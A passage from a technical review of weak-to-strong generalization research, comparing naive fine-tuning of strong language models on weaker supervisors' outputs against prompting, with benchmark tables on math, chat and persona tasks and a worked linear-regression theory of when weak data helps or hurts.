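A later study, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), shows how far scores on these 500 problems can be off. It tested DeepSeek models on the same 500 problems and again on 5,000. The supervisor's score fell from 11.4% to 9.3%. One student's score fell from 19.6% to 17.6%, and its PGR dropped from 100% to 76%. Shi and colleagues judged the smaller test representative because accuracy was broadly similar on both. But these accuracy shifts of about 2 points are larger than the 1.6-point gap between Gemma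 2B and its student.

Only 644 of Gemma's 6,000 training solutions for MATH had the right final answer, so a real loss would be no surprise. The student trained on them still scored slightly above the strong model's zero-shot results on MATH, which were 6.4% and 7.2%. The student trained on Llama 2 7B's solutions scored 5.8%, below both, despite its positive PGR. These gaps amount to only a handful of problems, and the MATH experiments as a whole can't show whether naive fine-tuning helped or hurt.

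### A case where prompting did worse

Yang and colleagues also tried a newer pair, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as supervisor and Llama 3 70B as the strong model. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, few-shot prompting already drew out most of what Llama 3 70B could do. Training added little or made the model worse, which they attributed to instability. They give no scores for these tests, and their remark is about training in general, so it may apply to good training data as well as bad. If it does, even the strong ceiling would have been no better than few-shot prompting.

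They therefore moved to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems from several disciplines that had come out after Llama 3. The supervisor received no extra training and wrote solutions to 6,020 questions. No reference solutions were available to train a ceiling model, so there is no PGR. On 313 test problems, the results were:

- Llama 3 8B Instruct, zero-shot: 11.82%
- Llama 3 70B with four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt: 8.63%
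- Llama 3 70B after naive fine-tuning: 12.46%

Here training beat prompting by 3.83 points. The prompted model did worse than its much smaller supervisor, so the student could beat prompting just by matching the supervisor, and it solved only two more problems than the supervisor did. The comparison was also uneven because Meta had already trained the 8B model to follow instructions, while the 70B model was a base model prompted with four examples, which can't illustrate all of OlympicArena's question and answer types. Testing the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B would have shown how much of the base model's ability the prompt failed to bring out.

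The direction of the result fits Burns and colleagues' conjecture that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning when the test resembles the pretraining data. Llama 3 70B's pretraining data probably included a lot of text like GSM8K and less like OlympicArena. But the evidence is weak, because the student beat the prompted model by 12 problems, about 1.6 standard errors, and the supervisor, the strong model and the difficulty of the questions all changed along with the dataset.

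### Newer models

Shi and colleagues came close to repeating the GSM8K and MATH experiments. They used the same training questions with two newer strong models, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B, each with a small chat model from its own family as supervisor, and they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Naive fine-tuning gave a positive PGR in all four cases:

| Strong student | Test | Weak floor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
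|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 0.66 |

The study reports no scores for the two strong models before training, so the gain over prompting is unknown in every row. It is most doubtful in the first row, where the PGR is about the same as that of Gemma's student on GSM8K and the strong model is Llama 3 70B, for which Yang and colleagues found that prompting was already enough. If Llama 3 70B could score more than 75.2% with a good prompt, training left it worse than prompting here too.

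In another test, Shi and colleagues removed the worked steps and trained Llama 3 70B only on the supervisor's final answers to GSM8K questions. The student scored 13.6%, against 14.6% for a supervisor that also answered directly. The negative PGR, −0.06, is within sampling error. The same strong model reached 75.2% after training on full solutions, so leaving out the reasoning was far worse on this test than any harm from a weak supervisor's written reasoning.

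A study that does report the strong model's scores before training found both losses and gains. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all of a weaker model's responses to MATH questions. The weaker models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, both already trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The prompted baseline was zero-shot.

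| Test | Prompted baseline | 0.5B supervisor | Its student | 1.5B supervisor | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 60.2 | 32.2 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 71.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.6 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 34.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| Minerva | 13.6 | 9.9 | 26.8 | 21.3 | 37.5 |

With the smaller supervisor, the student lost 8.2 points on MATH and 9.3 on OlympiadBench, more than sampling error would explain. The drop on AMC 2023 was only two problems out of 40. The study's version of PGR uses a model trained with reinforcement learning as its ceiling. On MATH, the student's PGR was 41%, while the untrained model would have scored 58%. As with Gemma's student, the score was positive despite a loss, but here the student did worse than even a zero-shot prompt.

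By contrast, on Minerva, a set of university-level questions, the student of the smaller supervisor scored almost twice the prompted baseline. That baseline is oddly low, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, did worse than a general model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its scores also varied widely with the prompt and the answer format in the studies of reinforcement learning, so part of the gain on Minerva may come from more readable answers. If its baselines on the other tests were also too low, the losses there were larger than they appear.

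The larger supervisor improved the student on all four tests. On MATH, this supervisor was almost as good as the untrained student, while the smaller one was 28 points worse. The students with 14 and 32 billion parameters mostly gained too, but Yuan and colleagues never paired them with a supervisor as weak as the 0.5B model. In several of those pairs, the supervisor was smaller than the student but not weaker. The 14B supervisor scored 80.6% on MATH, while its 32B student scored 60.4% before training and 83.6% after. None of these comparisons includes weak few-shot prompting, the baseline that Llama 2 70B fell below after training.

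The most recent results, from 2026, are in *Trust Functions*, which uses a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, for mathematics. The student writes its own solutions and receives a reward when its final answer matches the supervisor's, so it never trains on the supervisor's wording. The paper measures "recovery" from the untrained student's score, so it is the same quantity as the gain ratio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained with unfiltered answers from Gemma 3 1B, fell from 45.8% to 43.0% on the 500 MATH problems. Training on correct answers would have raised it to 51.7%, so its recovery was −47%. The supervisor scored 43.5%, so this student, too, ended up close to its supervisor, although a fall of 2.8 points on 500 problems is not conclusive.

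Qwen3 students improved under the same method. On AIME, a difficult American competition, Qwen3 8B rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with a supervisor that scored only 4.3%, and its recovery was 84%. Earlier work found that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are unrelated to the right answer. *Trust Functions* therefore included the Llama experiment, in which the gain from unfiltered answers disappeared.

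Training directly on a weaker model's outputs has also lowered scores outside mathematics. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a 3B model's outputs reduced its average score on alignment benchmarks from 35.2 to 23.4, close to the 3B model's 22.8.

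## GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini trained on weak answers, and losses on other kinds of text

Outside mathematics, weak outputs often contain something the trainer wants besides correct answers, such as a tone or a way of explaining things. A student can then improve in one respect and get worse in another, which a single accuracy score won't show. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), the first version of a paper they later retitled, scored correctness and style separately. Its student was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. The 2025 revision added mathematics problems and a second student, GPT-4o mini.

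### Learning to talk like a pirate

The supervisors were Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, two small open chat models. They were told to answer the first 100 questions in Dolly, a public set of questions and instructions, as a pirate would. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the pirate answers through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In both training and testing, they told the student only that it was an AI assistant that responds to questions, so it had to pick up the persona from the answers.

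Somerstep and colleagues chose this task because how well a model imitates a pirate has little to do with whether its answer is right. Their supervisors were better at the imitation than at answering correctly. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, one supervisor, Falcon, gave a hearty greeting and named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

The tests were 100-question versions of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions; AlpacaEval, which has general requests; and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions. On MMLU, the models also explained their choices, so there was prose to grade. GPT-4 graded each response 20 times from 1 to 10 for content and for style, and the researchers averaged the scores. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4o graded each response 10 times.

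These are the 2024 scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with content first and style second:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Llama 2 7B's answers | Trained on Falcon 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 8.81 / 1.01 | 6.77 / 9.50 | 4.41 / 7.83 |
| AlpacaEval | 9.31 / 1.09 | 8.60 / 9.34 | 4.93 / 7.28 |
| MMLU | 8.99 / 1.03 | 7.62 / 1.05 | 5.49 / 6.97 |

Training on Falcon's answers raised the style score by 6 to 7 points and lowered the content score by 3.5 to 4.4. The researchers' mathematical model of naive fine-tuning predicts this pattern. Training on Llama's answers lowered the content score less, by 0.7 to 2 points, which the researchers attribute to the better quality of those answers. The table has no scores for the supervisors, so it gives no PGR and doesn't show how much worse Falcon's answers were than Llama's.

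On MMLU, training on Llama's answers lowered the student's content score by 1.4 points without making it talk like a pirate at all.

The content score can collapse when the trained model doesn't answer the question. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the untrained model listed "conduct", "construct", "destruct" and others. After training on Falcon's answers, the model greeted the user as a pirate, said it would instruct them to come up with words that rhyme with the given word, and ended with a wink, but gave no rhymes. In another example, the trained model gave a wrong answer. Asked how porcupines attack, it repeated the popular myth that they shoot their quills at their enemies, and pretended to fire some at the user. The judge gave this response 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

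The supervisors' instructions may have encouraged responses like the one about rhymes. The researchers told both supervisors to respond in the style of a pirate even if they didn't know the answer. A weak model that follows this instruction will sometimes write like a pirate without answering the question, and naive fine-tuning makes the student more likely to do the same. Part of the loss may therefore come from this instruction, and a different one might have produced less harmful training data.

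### How much the pirate scores can show

The content score covers more than accuracy, since the judge's instructions also list helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. A student that had only learned to give short, correct answers would therefore lose points too. The examples show that some responses were truly bad, but the averages don't separate wrong answers from those that lack detail.

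Each test has only 100 questions, so sampling error matters, and the 2024 tables don't show how much scores varied between questions. The 1-to-10 scale still sets a rough limit, because the standard deviation can't be more than 4.5. An average over 100 questions therefore has a standard error of at most 0.45, and the difference between two independent averages has one of at most about 0.64. The losses from Falcon's answers are more than five times that, so the choice of questions can't explain them. The 0.7-point loss on AlpacaEval with Llama's answers could be chance. Grading each response 20 times doesn't reduce this error, because it only averages out the judge's inconsistency.

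A model judge could also have marked the answers down for sounding like a pirate. In the same study, the researchers trained other copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on pirate answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written itself, after inferring the style from the weak answers. When the style came from Falcon's answers, the student scored 7.5 to 9.7 for style, and its content scores were only 0.03 to 0.85 points below the untrained model's. The judge evidently gave pirate-style answers high marks for content, so most of the loss must come from the content of Falcon's answers.

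The larger gap in the evidence is that Somerstep and colleagues didn't test the untrained model with a prompt to talk like a pirate. The model scored about 1 for style because it hadn't been asked for that style. The test would have been cheap, since they put the cost of all their experiments at about $160.

The researchers do show one response that hints at the result. They put some of the weak pirate answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt, left its weights unchanged, and asked it the question about Billy the Kid. It answered in a pirate's voice and named Paul Newman. They used this method, weak few-shot prompting, as a step in preparing better training data. The 2024 tables have no scores for such responses, and one good answer proves little. But if the prompted model could do this regularly, it would match the naive student in style and clearly beat it in content. The study's apparent trade-off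 between style and content would then be a loss compared with prompting.

### Analogies and false biographies

The second task in the 2024 version, explaining difficult science through analogies, was closer to something people might want from a very capable model. The researchers told the supervisor, Llama 2 7B, to use analogies and keep its answers under five sentences. For the principle of least action, it described a river that flows down a mountain in the way that minimizes its total energy. This clear analogy gets the physics wrong because the principle concerns action, not energy. Action is a quantity that depends on a system's whole path.

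On scales from 0 to 10, the untrained GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9.93 for accuracy and 0.30 for its use of analogies. After training on Llama's answers, it scored 9.42 and 9.28. The half-point loss in accuracy is much smaller than most of the losses in the pirate task, perhaps partly because the judge graded accuracy alone here, without depth or detail. Again, nobody asked the untrained model for analogies, so the 9-point rise shows that the student learned the technique, but it doesn't show that the student needed training to use it.

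The revised version reports results for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a task whose training text was deliberately degraded rather than written by a naturally weak model. The researchers had an OpenAI model write short biographies of famous women, one for each of 52 jobs held mostly by men, and then had a model add factual errors. In one, the astronomer Vera Rubin became a French botanist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The aim was to teach the students to write about women more often without becoming less accurate.

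| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of stories about women before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.97 | 7.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.76 | 6.81 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Both students lost accuracy, and GPT-4o mini, the newer model, lost more. The accuracy test asked for biographies of the same 52 women, so the students may have repeated false statements they had trained on. A test with other women would show whether they had become less accurate in general. The errors in the training text were deliberate and often absurd, while a real weak supervisor would get many of the biographies right. These results show that false training text can make a strong model less accurate, but they are a poor guide to how much harm an ordinary weak supervisor would do.

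### Mathematics with chat models

For GSM8K and MATH, the revised version took its weak solutions from the setup of Yang and colleagues, with Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B as supervisors. Naive fine-tuning often left GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini less accurate than without training. The paper charts these results without giving exact scores, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

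The comparison is fairer than in the pirate task because a mathematics question already tells a chat model what to do, so its zero-shot score is a reasonable prompted baseline. Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 70B beat its zero-shot scores on GSM8K after training on Gemma's mostly wrong solutions, but it was a base model, and those scores were far below what it could do. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini to answer questions, so training on weak solutions had less hidden ability to bring out and could more easily do net harm.

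The two studies also marked answers differently. Yang and colleagues checked whether the final answer was right. Somerstep and colleagues had a model grade the answers, telling it to give a point only if both the answer and the reasoning agreed with the reference solution. A student that had learned from its weak supervisor to skip steps could therefore lose the point for a problem it had solved. This may explain some of the measured loss, and the two studies' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

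### Chat responses

The best numerical evidence outside mathematics comes from general chat. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which found the large loss for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset for chat models. Each score is the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to one from a fixed reference model. The judge and the reference model were both versions of GPT-4. Two of the four rates are adjusted for length or style.

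| Student | 3B supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | 22.8 | 35.2 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.8 | 26.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B after preference training | 37.8 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B after preference training | 31.3 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

The last supervisor's score is recalculated from its four win rates, because the paper's printed average, 29.6, doesn't match them.

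Both students lost about 12 points when trained on answers from the ordinary 3B supervisors. The score before training is a fair zero-shot baseline because all these models had already learned to follow instructions and the test prompts are ordinary requests. Llama 3 8B also ended up almost 8 points below its supervisor's score of 21.8, so imitating the supervisor's overall quality can't account for the whole loss.

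The result held up in several checks. Qwen's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 32.3 to 17.8, so shorter answers alone don't explain the students' losses. With GPT-5 as the judge, all the scores were lower, but the losses were still 12.0 and 12.1 points. In another round, with 10% human evaluation, they were 11.7 and 12.2. When each student learned from the other family's 3B model instead, the students scored 23.4 and 14.4, almost the same as before.

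Training on chat responses also lowered scores on tests that had little to do with chat. Qwen fell from 80.4% to 75.3% on GSM8K and from 71.8% to 67.6% on MMLU. Llama fell from 75.3% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 63.8% to 59.1% on MMLU. Both students did worse on all seven such benchmarks, though some drops were under 3 points.

The last two rows of the table show results with better supervisors. The researchers first trained the 3B models to favour highly rated responses over poorly rated ones. After this training, the supervisors were weaker than the untrained students only in size, and outscored them. Naive fine-tuning on the supervisors' answers did not cause the large losses seen with worse supervisors, but it raised the students' scores by only 0.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the win rates. Both students still scored below their supervisors.

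### Code, chess and summaries

The closest result for code is a gain from a different training method. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with an 8B supervisor from the same family. One of their comparison methods was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own programs and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the supervisor's at each token. This raised the student's average score on four sets of programming problems from 27.7 to 38.5, averaged over five checkpoints during training.

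This doesn't show what naive fine-tuning on weak code would do, because the student never trained on programs the supervisor had written. The supervisor was also better at coding than the untrained student, despite being smaller, as with the preference-trained chat models. It had gone through reinforcement learning on programming problems and scored 38.2, more than 10 points above the student. Park and colleagues didn't test a strong model trained on all the programs written by a supervisor that was worse at coding.

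Such a test would need a control, because fine-tuning on code can lower scores even when no weaker model wrote it. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on a company's own code repository. On average, the share of problems they solved on the first try fell by 24.1% on HumanEval and 11.7% on MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. The drops were about 6% on tests of reasoning about code. Before attributing a student's losses to the weak supervisor, researchers would have to train another copy of the student on correct programs for the same tasks.

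On chess, some students in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments scored below a model of the same size that was prompted zero-shot.

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a strong model summarizes better when simply prompted or after training on a weaker model's summaries. Scoring style and content separately would also be useful in such a test, since a summary can read well and still leave out the main point.

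## A simple model of when weak data makes a strong model worse

The experiments above found both gains and losses from training on weak outputs. Somerstep and colleagues have a small mathematical model that can produce either result, depending largely on how well the strong model does the task before training. Their model replaces language with regression, which means predicting a number from a list of other numbers.

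### A blend of concepts and a flawed supervisor

In this theory, the strong model has several concepts, or ways of responding, such as a standard assistant's or a pirate's. Before training, its answers are a weighted blend of them. The target is one of these concepts, so the model already has the skill and only needs to learn which concept to use. The weak supervisor demonstrates a corrupted version of the target concept, for example by answering like a pirate but naming the wrong actor.

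In symbols, a question is a vector x, and each concept is a vector whose dot product with x gives the predicted answer. The concept vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The target t and the supervisor w have overlap r = w·t, which is between 0 and 1, and w is perpendicular to every concept except t. The untrained model s is the weighted average of the concept vectors, and a is its weight on t.

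Fine-tuning minimizes the squared error on the supervisor's answers plus a penalty, of strength η, for moving away from s. The penalty stands for the fact that fine-tuning is usually short and often changes only part of a model. On average, the student ends up at

student = g·w + (1 − g)·s, where g = 1/(1 + η)

With g = 0, nothing has changed. With g = 1, the student is a copy of its supervisor. The error is the squared distance from the target, which is proportional to the average squared error of the predictions. Expanding the square gives

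error(g) = g²W + (1 − g)²S + 2g(1 − g)C

W = |w − t|² is the supervisor's error, S = |s − t|² is the untrained model's error, and C = (w − t)·(s − t) measures how much the two errors point in the same direction. C expands to ar − r − a + 1, which factors into (1 − a)(1 − r).

This is nearly Proposition 3.2, in which Somerstep and colleagues state that the student's expected error is at least

g²W + (1 − g)²S + g(1 − g)(1 − a)(1 − r)

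The published version lacks the factor of 2 on the last term. It is still a valid lower bound because that term is never negative, so halving it cannot raise the bound. A finite training set adds sampling error.

Unless the supervisor or the untrained model is already perfect, no value of g brings the error to zero. More weak data doesn't remove the harm from the supervisor's systematic errors, because it reduces the sampling error but leaves W unchanged. If the supervisor's mistakes are instead random and average out to the right answer, w equals t, and a student trained without the penalty approaches the target as the data grows, although it needs more data than it would with correct answers.

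### Two starting points

Suppose there is one competing concept and the supervisor is a unit vector with an overlap of 0.8. Three coordinates are then enough: the amounts of the target, the competitor, and the supervisor's flaw, which matches neither concept.

- Target: (1, 0, 0)
- Supervisor: (0.8, 0, 0.6), with an error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40
- Untrained model: (a, 1 − a, 0), with an error of 2(1 − a)²

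If the untrained model already puts a weight of 0.9 on the target, its error is 0.02. Here C = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the formula becomes

error(g) = 0.40g² + 0.02(1 − g)² + 0.04g(1 − g) = 0.02 + 0.38g²

Any weak data makes this model worse. Training removes some of the competitor, but it also adds the flaw and lowers the amount of the target, since the supervisor has only 0.8 of it.

If the untrained model puts only 0.3 on the target, its error is 0.98, C is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and

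error(g) = 0.40g² + 0.98(1 − g)² + 0.28g(1 − g) = 0.98 − 1.68g + 1.10g²

The error is lowest, at about 0.34, when g = 1.68/2.20, or about 0.76. This student has a lower error than both the untrained model (0.98) and the supervisor (0.40). It is at about (0.68, 0.17, 0.46), so it has much more of the target than before but has also picked up a large part of the flaw. GPT-3.5 Turbo's pirate training similarly improved its style and worsened its content.

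The next table gives the results for more starting weights. The supervisor's error is 0.400 throughout.

| Starting weight on target | Untrained error | Error at g = 0.5 | Best g | Error at best g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.980 | 0.415 | 0.76 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.57 | 0.271 |
| 0.7 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.26 | 0.149 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.10 | 0.076 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.020 |

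At g = 0.5, a better starting model always produces a better student, but training helps less as the starting model improves and eventually hurts. The last student has less than a third of its supervisor's error but almost six times the error of the model it started from.

A small amount of weak data helps only when S is larger than C. With one competing concept, this means the starting weight must be below (1 + r)/2. That limit is 0.9 for this supervisor, so the first worked case lies exactly on it. For a supervisor with an overlap of 0.9, the limit would be 0.95. Just below the limit, only very light training helps. With a starting weight of 0.8, any g above 0.2 leaves the student worse than the untrained model.

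Somerstep and colleagues treat prompts as shifting the weights, so a good prompt acts like a higher starting weight on the target. Suppose the unprompted model has a weight of 0.3 and a prompt raises it to 0.6. The prompted error is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. The best student that training can produce from the unprompted model has an error of 0.34, which is much better than the unprompted model but slightly worse than the prompted one. Llama 2 70B showed the same pattern on GSM8K, where training on Gemma's solutions worked better than both zero-shot prompts but worse than a prompt with four examples.

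Training could also start from the prompted model, by using the same prompt during training. The better prompting works, the less weak data can then add. With a starting weight of 0.6, the best student would have an error of 0.22, so weak data would still add something, but with a starting weight of 0.9 it would add nothing.

### How flawed examples can point to the right concept

The prompt that raises the weight can itself consist of weak examples. In this theory, the model treats the examples as evidence about which concept is in use and updates its weights by Bayes' rule. The new weight of a concept is proportional to its old weight multiplied by

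exp(−(sum of squared errors when the concept predicts the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ is the size of the random noise in the answers. The examples don't have to be accurate. They only have to be closer to the target than to any other concept. In the worked cases, the squared distance from the supervisor to the target is 0.40, and to the competitor it is 2, so the examples favour the target. The model then answers with its own version of that concept, and the supervisor's flaw never enters the answer.

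If σ = 0.5, the starting weight is 0.3, and inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the paper, a typical example multiplies the odds in favour of the target by about 2.9. Two examples raise the weight to about 0.78, with an error of about 0.09, and four raise it to about 0.97, with an error of about 0.002. The best student's error is 0.34. Individual prompts would vary a good deal around these figures.

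Theorem 4.3 puts a bound on this process. It concerns a student that trains on m new answers written by the prompted strong model, a method called refinement. With n weak examples in each prompt, the student's expected error is at most a constant times

dσ²/m + Σ (αₖ/a)·exp(−nρ), where ρ = r²/(36σ²)

The sum runs over the competing concepts, αₖ is the starting weight of each, and d is the length of x. The first term is ordinary sampling error from the later training. The second comes from the weight that the prompt leaves on wrong concepts, and it falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. A worse supervisor has a smaller overlap r, so the second term falls more slowly. In Proposition 3.2, a term for the supervisor's flaw remains however many examples there are, but this bound has no such term.

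This is consistent with how much four mostly wrong solutions from Gemma 2B raised Llama 2 70B's score. That result doesn't test the theorem, though, because nobody has measured the weights inside Llama 2 70B. The proof also assumes that the model treats the examples as independent. For a more realistic model of text, Somerstep and colleagues prove only that the prompted answer eventually becomes right, not how quickly.

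A follow-up by the same group, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), is less optimistic. It points out that a strong model can't be expected to know its supervisor's particular bias. With a fixed number of examples per prompt, some weight generally stays on the wrong concepts, no matter how many questions the model answers. In the paper's persona test with GPT-4o mini, naive fine-tuning reduced accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. So prompting with weak examples also has a lasting error, but it comes from weight spread across concepts rather than from copying the supervisor's mistakes.

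### Theories that predict gains

Several other theories predict that naive fine-tuning will succeed, but their predictions are based on comparing the student with its supervisor. They can therefore be correct about a student that Somerstep and colleagues would count as a failure.

The simplest is a theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For regression with squared error, they prove that

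student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. The theorem requires the student to find the best fit to the supervisor within a convex set of functions that contains the correct one. A set is convex if any average of two functions in it is also in it. Both conditions can hold when training changes only the last linear layer of a network whose earlier layers already represent the data well. The proof treats functions as points. The student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem relates its distances to the supervisor and the correct function.

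The worked example can satisfy these conditions. Suppose the student can combine the target and the competitor in any amounts but can't represent the supervisor's flaw. Its best fit to the supervisor, (0.8, 0, 0.6), is then (0.8, 0, 0). This fit has an error of 0.04 and a misfit of 0.36, which add up to the supervisor's error of 0.40. But an untrained model with a weight of 0.9 on the target has an error of 0.02, so training doubles its error. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it doesn't include the untrained model's error, and the best fit is the same wherever training starts.

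If the student can represent the flaw and trains until it copies the supervisor completely, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. This is the g = 1 case of the model by Somerstep and colleagues. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for classification, where the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. If a prompted model's error is below the supervisor's by more than that amount, the student must do worse than the prompted model.

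*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses similarity between examples to explain how a student can outperform its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one film review but labels most of its close paraphrases correctly. A student that gives similar texts the same label can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong. The paper's bound on the student's error can therefore be lower than the supervisor's error rate. The bound is less useful when the supervisor makes the same mistake on every similar text, because the student then has no correctly labelled paraphrases to learn from.

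They tested this on film reviews, using a crude supervisor that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student corrected the supervisor's errors only on negative reviews, where the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student was wrong 4% of the time in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student's worst result was 35%. The student was a linear classifier trained on numerical representations of the reviews, so there was no prompted model to compare it with.

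*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) reports the most striking gain. The supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses, and the student could represent the supervisor perfectly, yet the student's accuracy approaches 100% with enough weakly labelled examples, though it stays at chance with too few. Wu and Sahai present this as a case where naive fine-tuning works, in contrast to the result of Somerstep and colleagues. But their training is equivalent to starting a linear classifier from zero, so the untrained student has no ability to lose.

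A near-perfect fit to the weak training labels isn't always harmful. In a worked example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), the student fits the supervisor's training outputs almost exactly, yet its test error is about 0.16, compared with about 0.40 for the supervisor. The student's representation contains a clean signal for the right answer, and the student memorizes the supervisor's noise using irrelevant features that have little effect on new questions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) has a similar result for nonlinear networks when labelled data is scarce. There, overfitting can be harmful, but it is harmless when there are enough weakly labelled examples relative to the noise and the strength of the signal.

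### Pretraining and the untrained model's score

These theories mostly take the strong model's knowledge as given. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study where it comes from. In their nonlinear model, a student that starts from random weights can't learn the task even from correct answers. Pretraining puts the student close enough to the target for training to work. Their bound on the error after T training steps has the form

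cᵀ·D₀ + (1 − cᵀ)·D∞, with c just below 1

plus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. D₀ is the largest starting error the theory allows, and D∞ is a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias and the noise in training. As in the linear model, the result is a weighted average that moves from the starting point towards a limit influenced by the supervisor.

The theory assumes that D∞ is below D₀, so the bound improves with training. But a well-pretrained model may start much closer to the target than D₀. If its error starts below D∞, its error could rise during training without violating the bound. In the simulations, well-initialized students quickly beat the supervisor, but with very long training their error slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level.

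The researchers also trained students from 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B and 317 from OLMo 7B, with 1B supervisors from the same families. The students judged which of two chat responses people would prefer. Students from early checkpoints did poorly, later ones beat their supervisors, and then the scores levelled off. This is good evidence that pretraining matters for beating a supervisor, but the students weren't compared with prompting, so the gain over prompting may not have grown too. More pretraining could raise the prompted baseline as fast as the student's score, or faster, as happens in the table above when the starting weight rises.

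### What the linear model leaves out

No one has measured a, r or g for a language model, so the linear model can explain a loss afterwards but can't predict its size. It does predict that keeping the student closer to the original model should protect its accuracy and reduce what it learns from the supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues tested this on the pirate task by adding the strong model's own answers to GPT-4o mini's training data. They report better accuracy and weaker transfer of the style, as predicted.

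The model also uses one value of g for every question, but real training may help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Squared error changes smoothly, whereas a mathematics answer is right or wrong, so a small change in the student may change no answers or many at once. The theory represents the trained student as a single vector that no longer has separate concepts, so it can't describe a student that has kept its old ability and would show it again with a different prompt.

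Some assumptions may make weak data look worse than it is. Because the supervisor is perpendicular to every competing concept, its error never cancels the strong model's. In general, C can be negative, which means the supervisor tends to err in the opposite direction from the strong model. Averaging the two then removes part of both errors, and some weak data will help even a good starting model.

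The same assumption may make prompting look safer than it is, because it rules out weak examples that resemble a wrong concept. A strong model has probably read many careless solutions in pretraining and can imitate them. If a weak supervisor regularly skips steps, its solutions may fit the concept "careless student" better than "correct mathematics", and more examples would then make the strong model more confident in the wrong concept. Somerstep and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their more realistic model of text.

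## Copying errors and copying a weaker way of reasoning

In the linear model, training moves the student towards its supervisor and so adds the supervisor's flaw to the student's answers. Training on written solutions with the next-token loss does the same, but there the flaw can be a wrong answer or a habit, such as leaving out steps. The experiments on Llama 2 70B partly separate the effects of these two kinds of flaw, and wrong answers explain only some of the drop in performance.

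### Why a perfect copy has the lowest loss

Suppose a student s trains on solutions written by a supervisor w. Averaged over everything the supervisor might write, the next-token loss is

average loss = H(w) + KL(w ‖ s)

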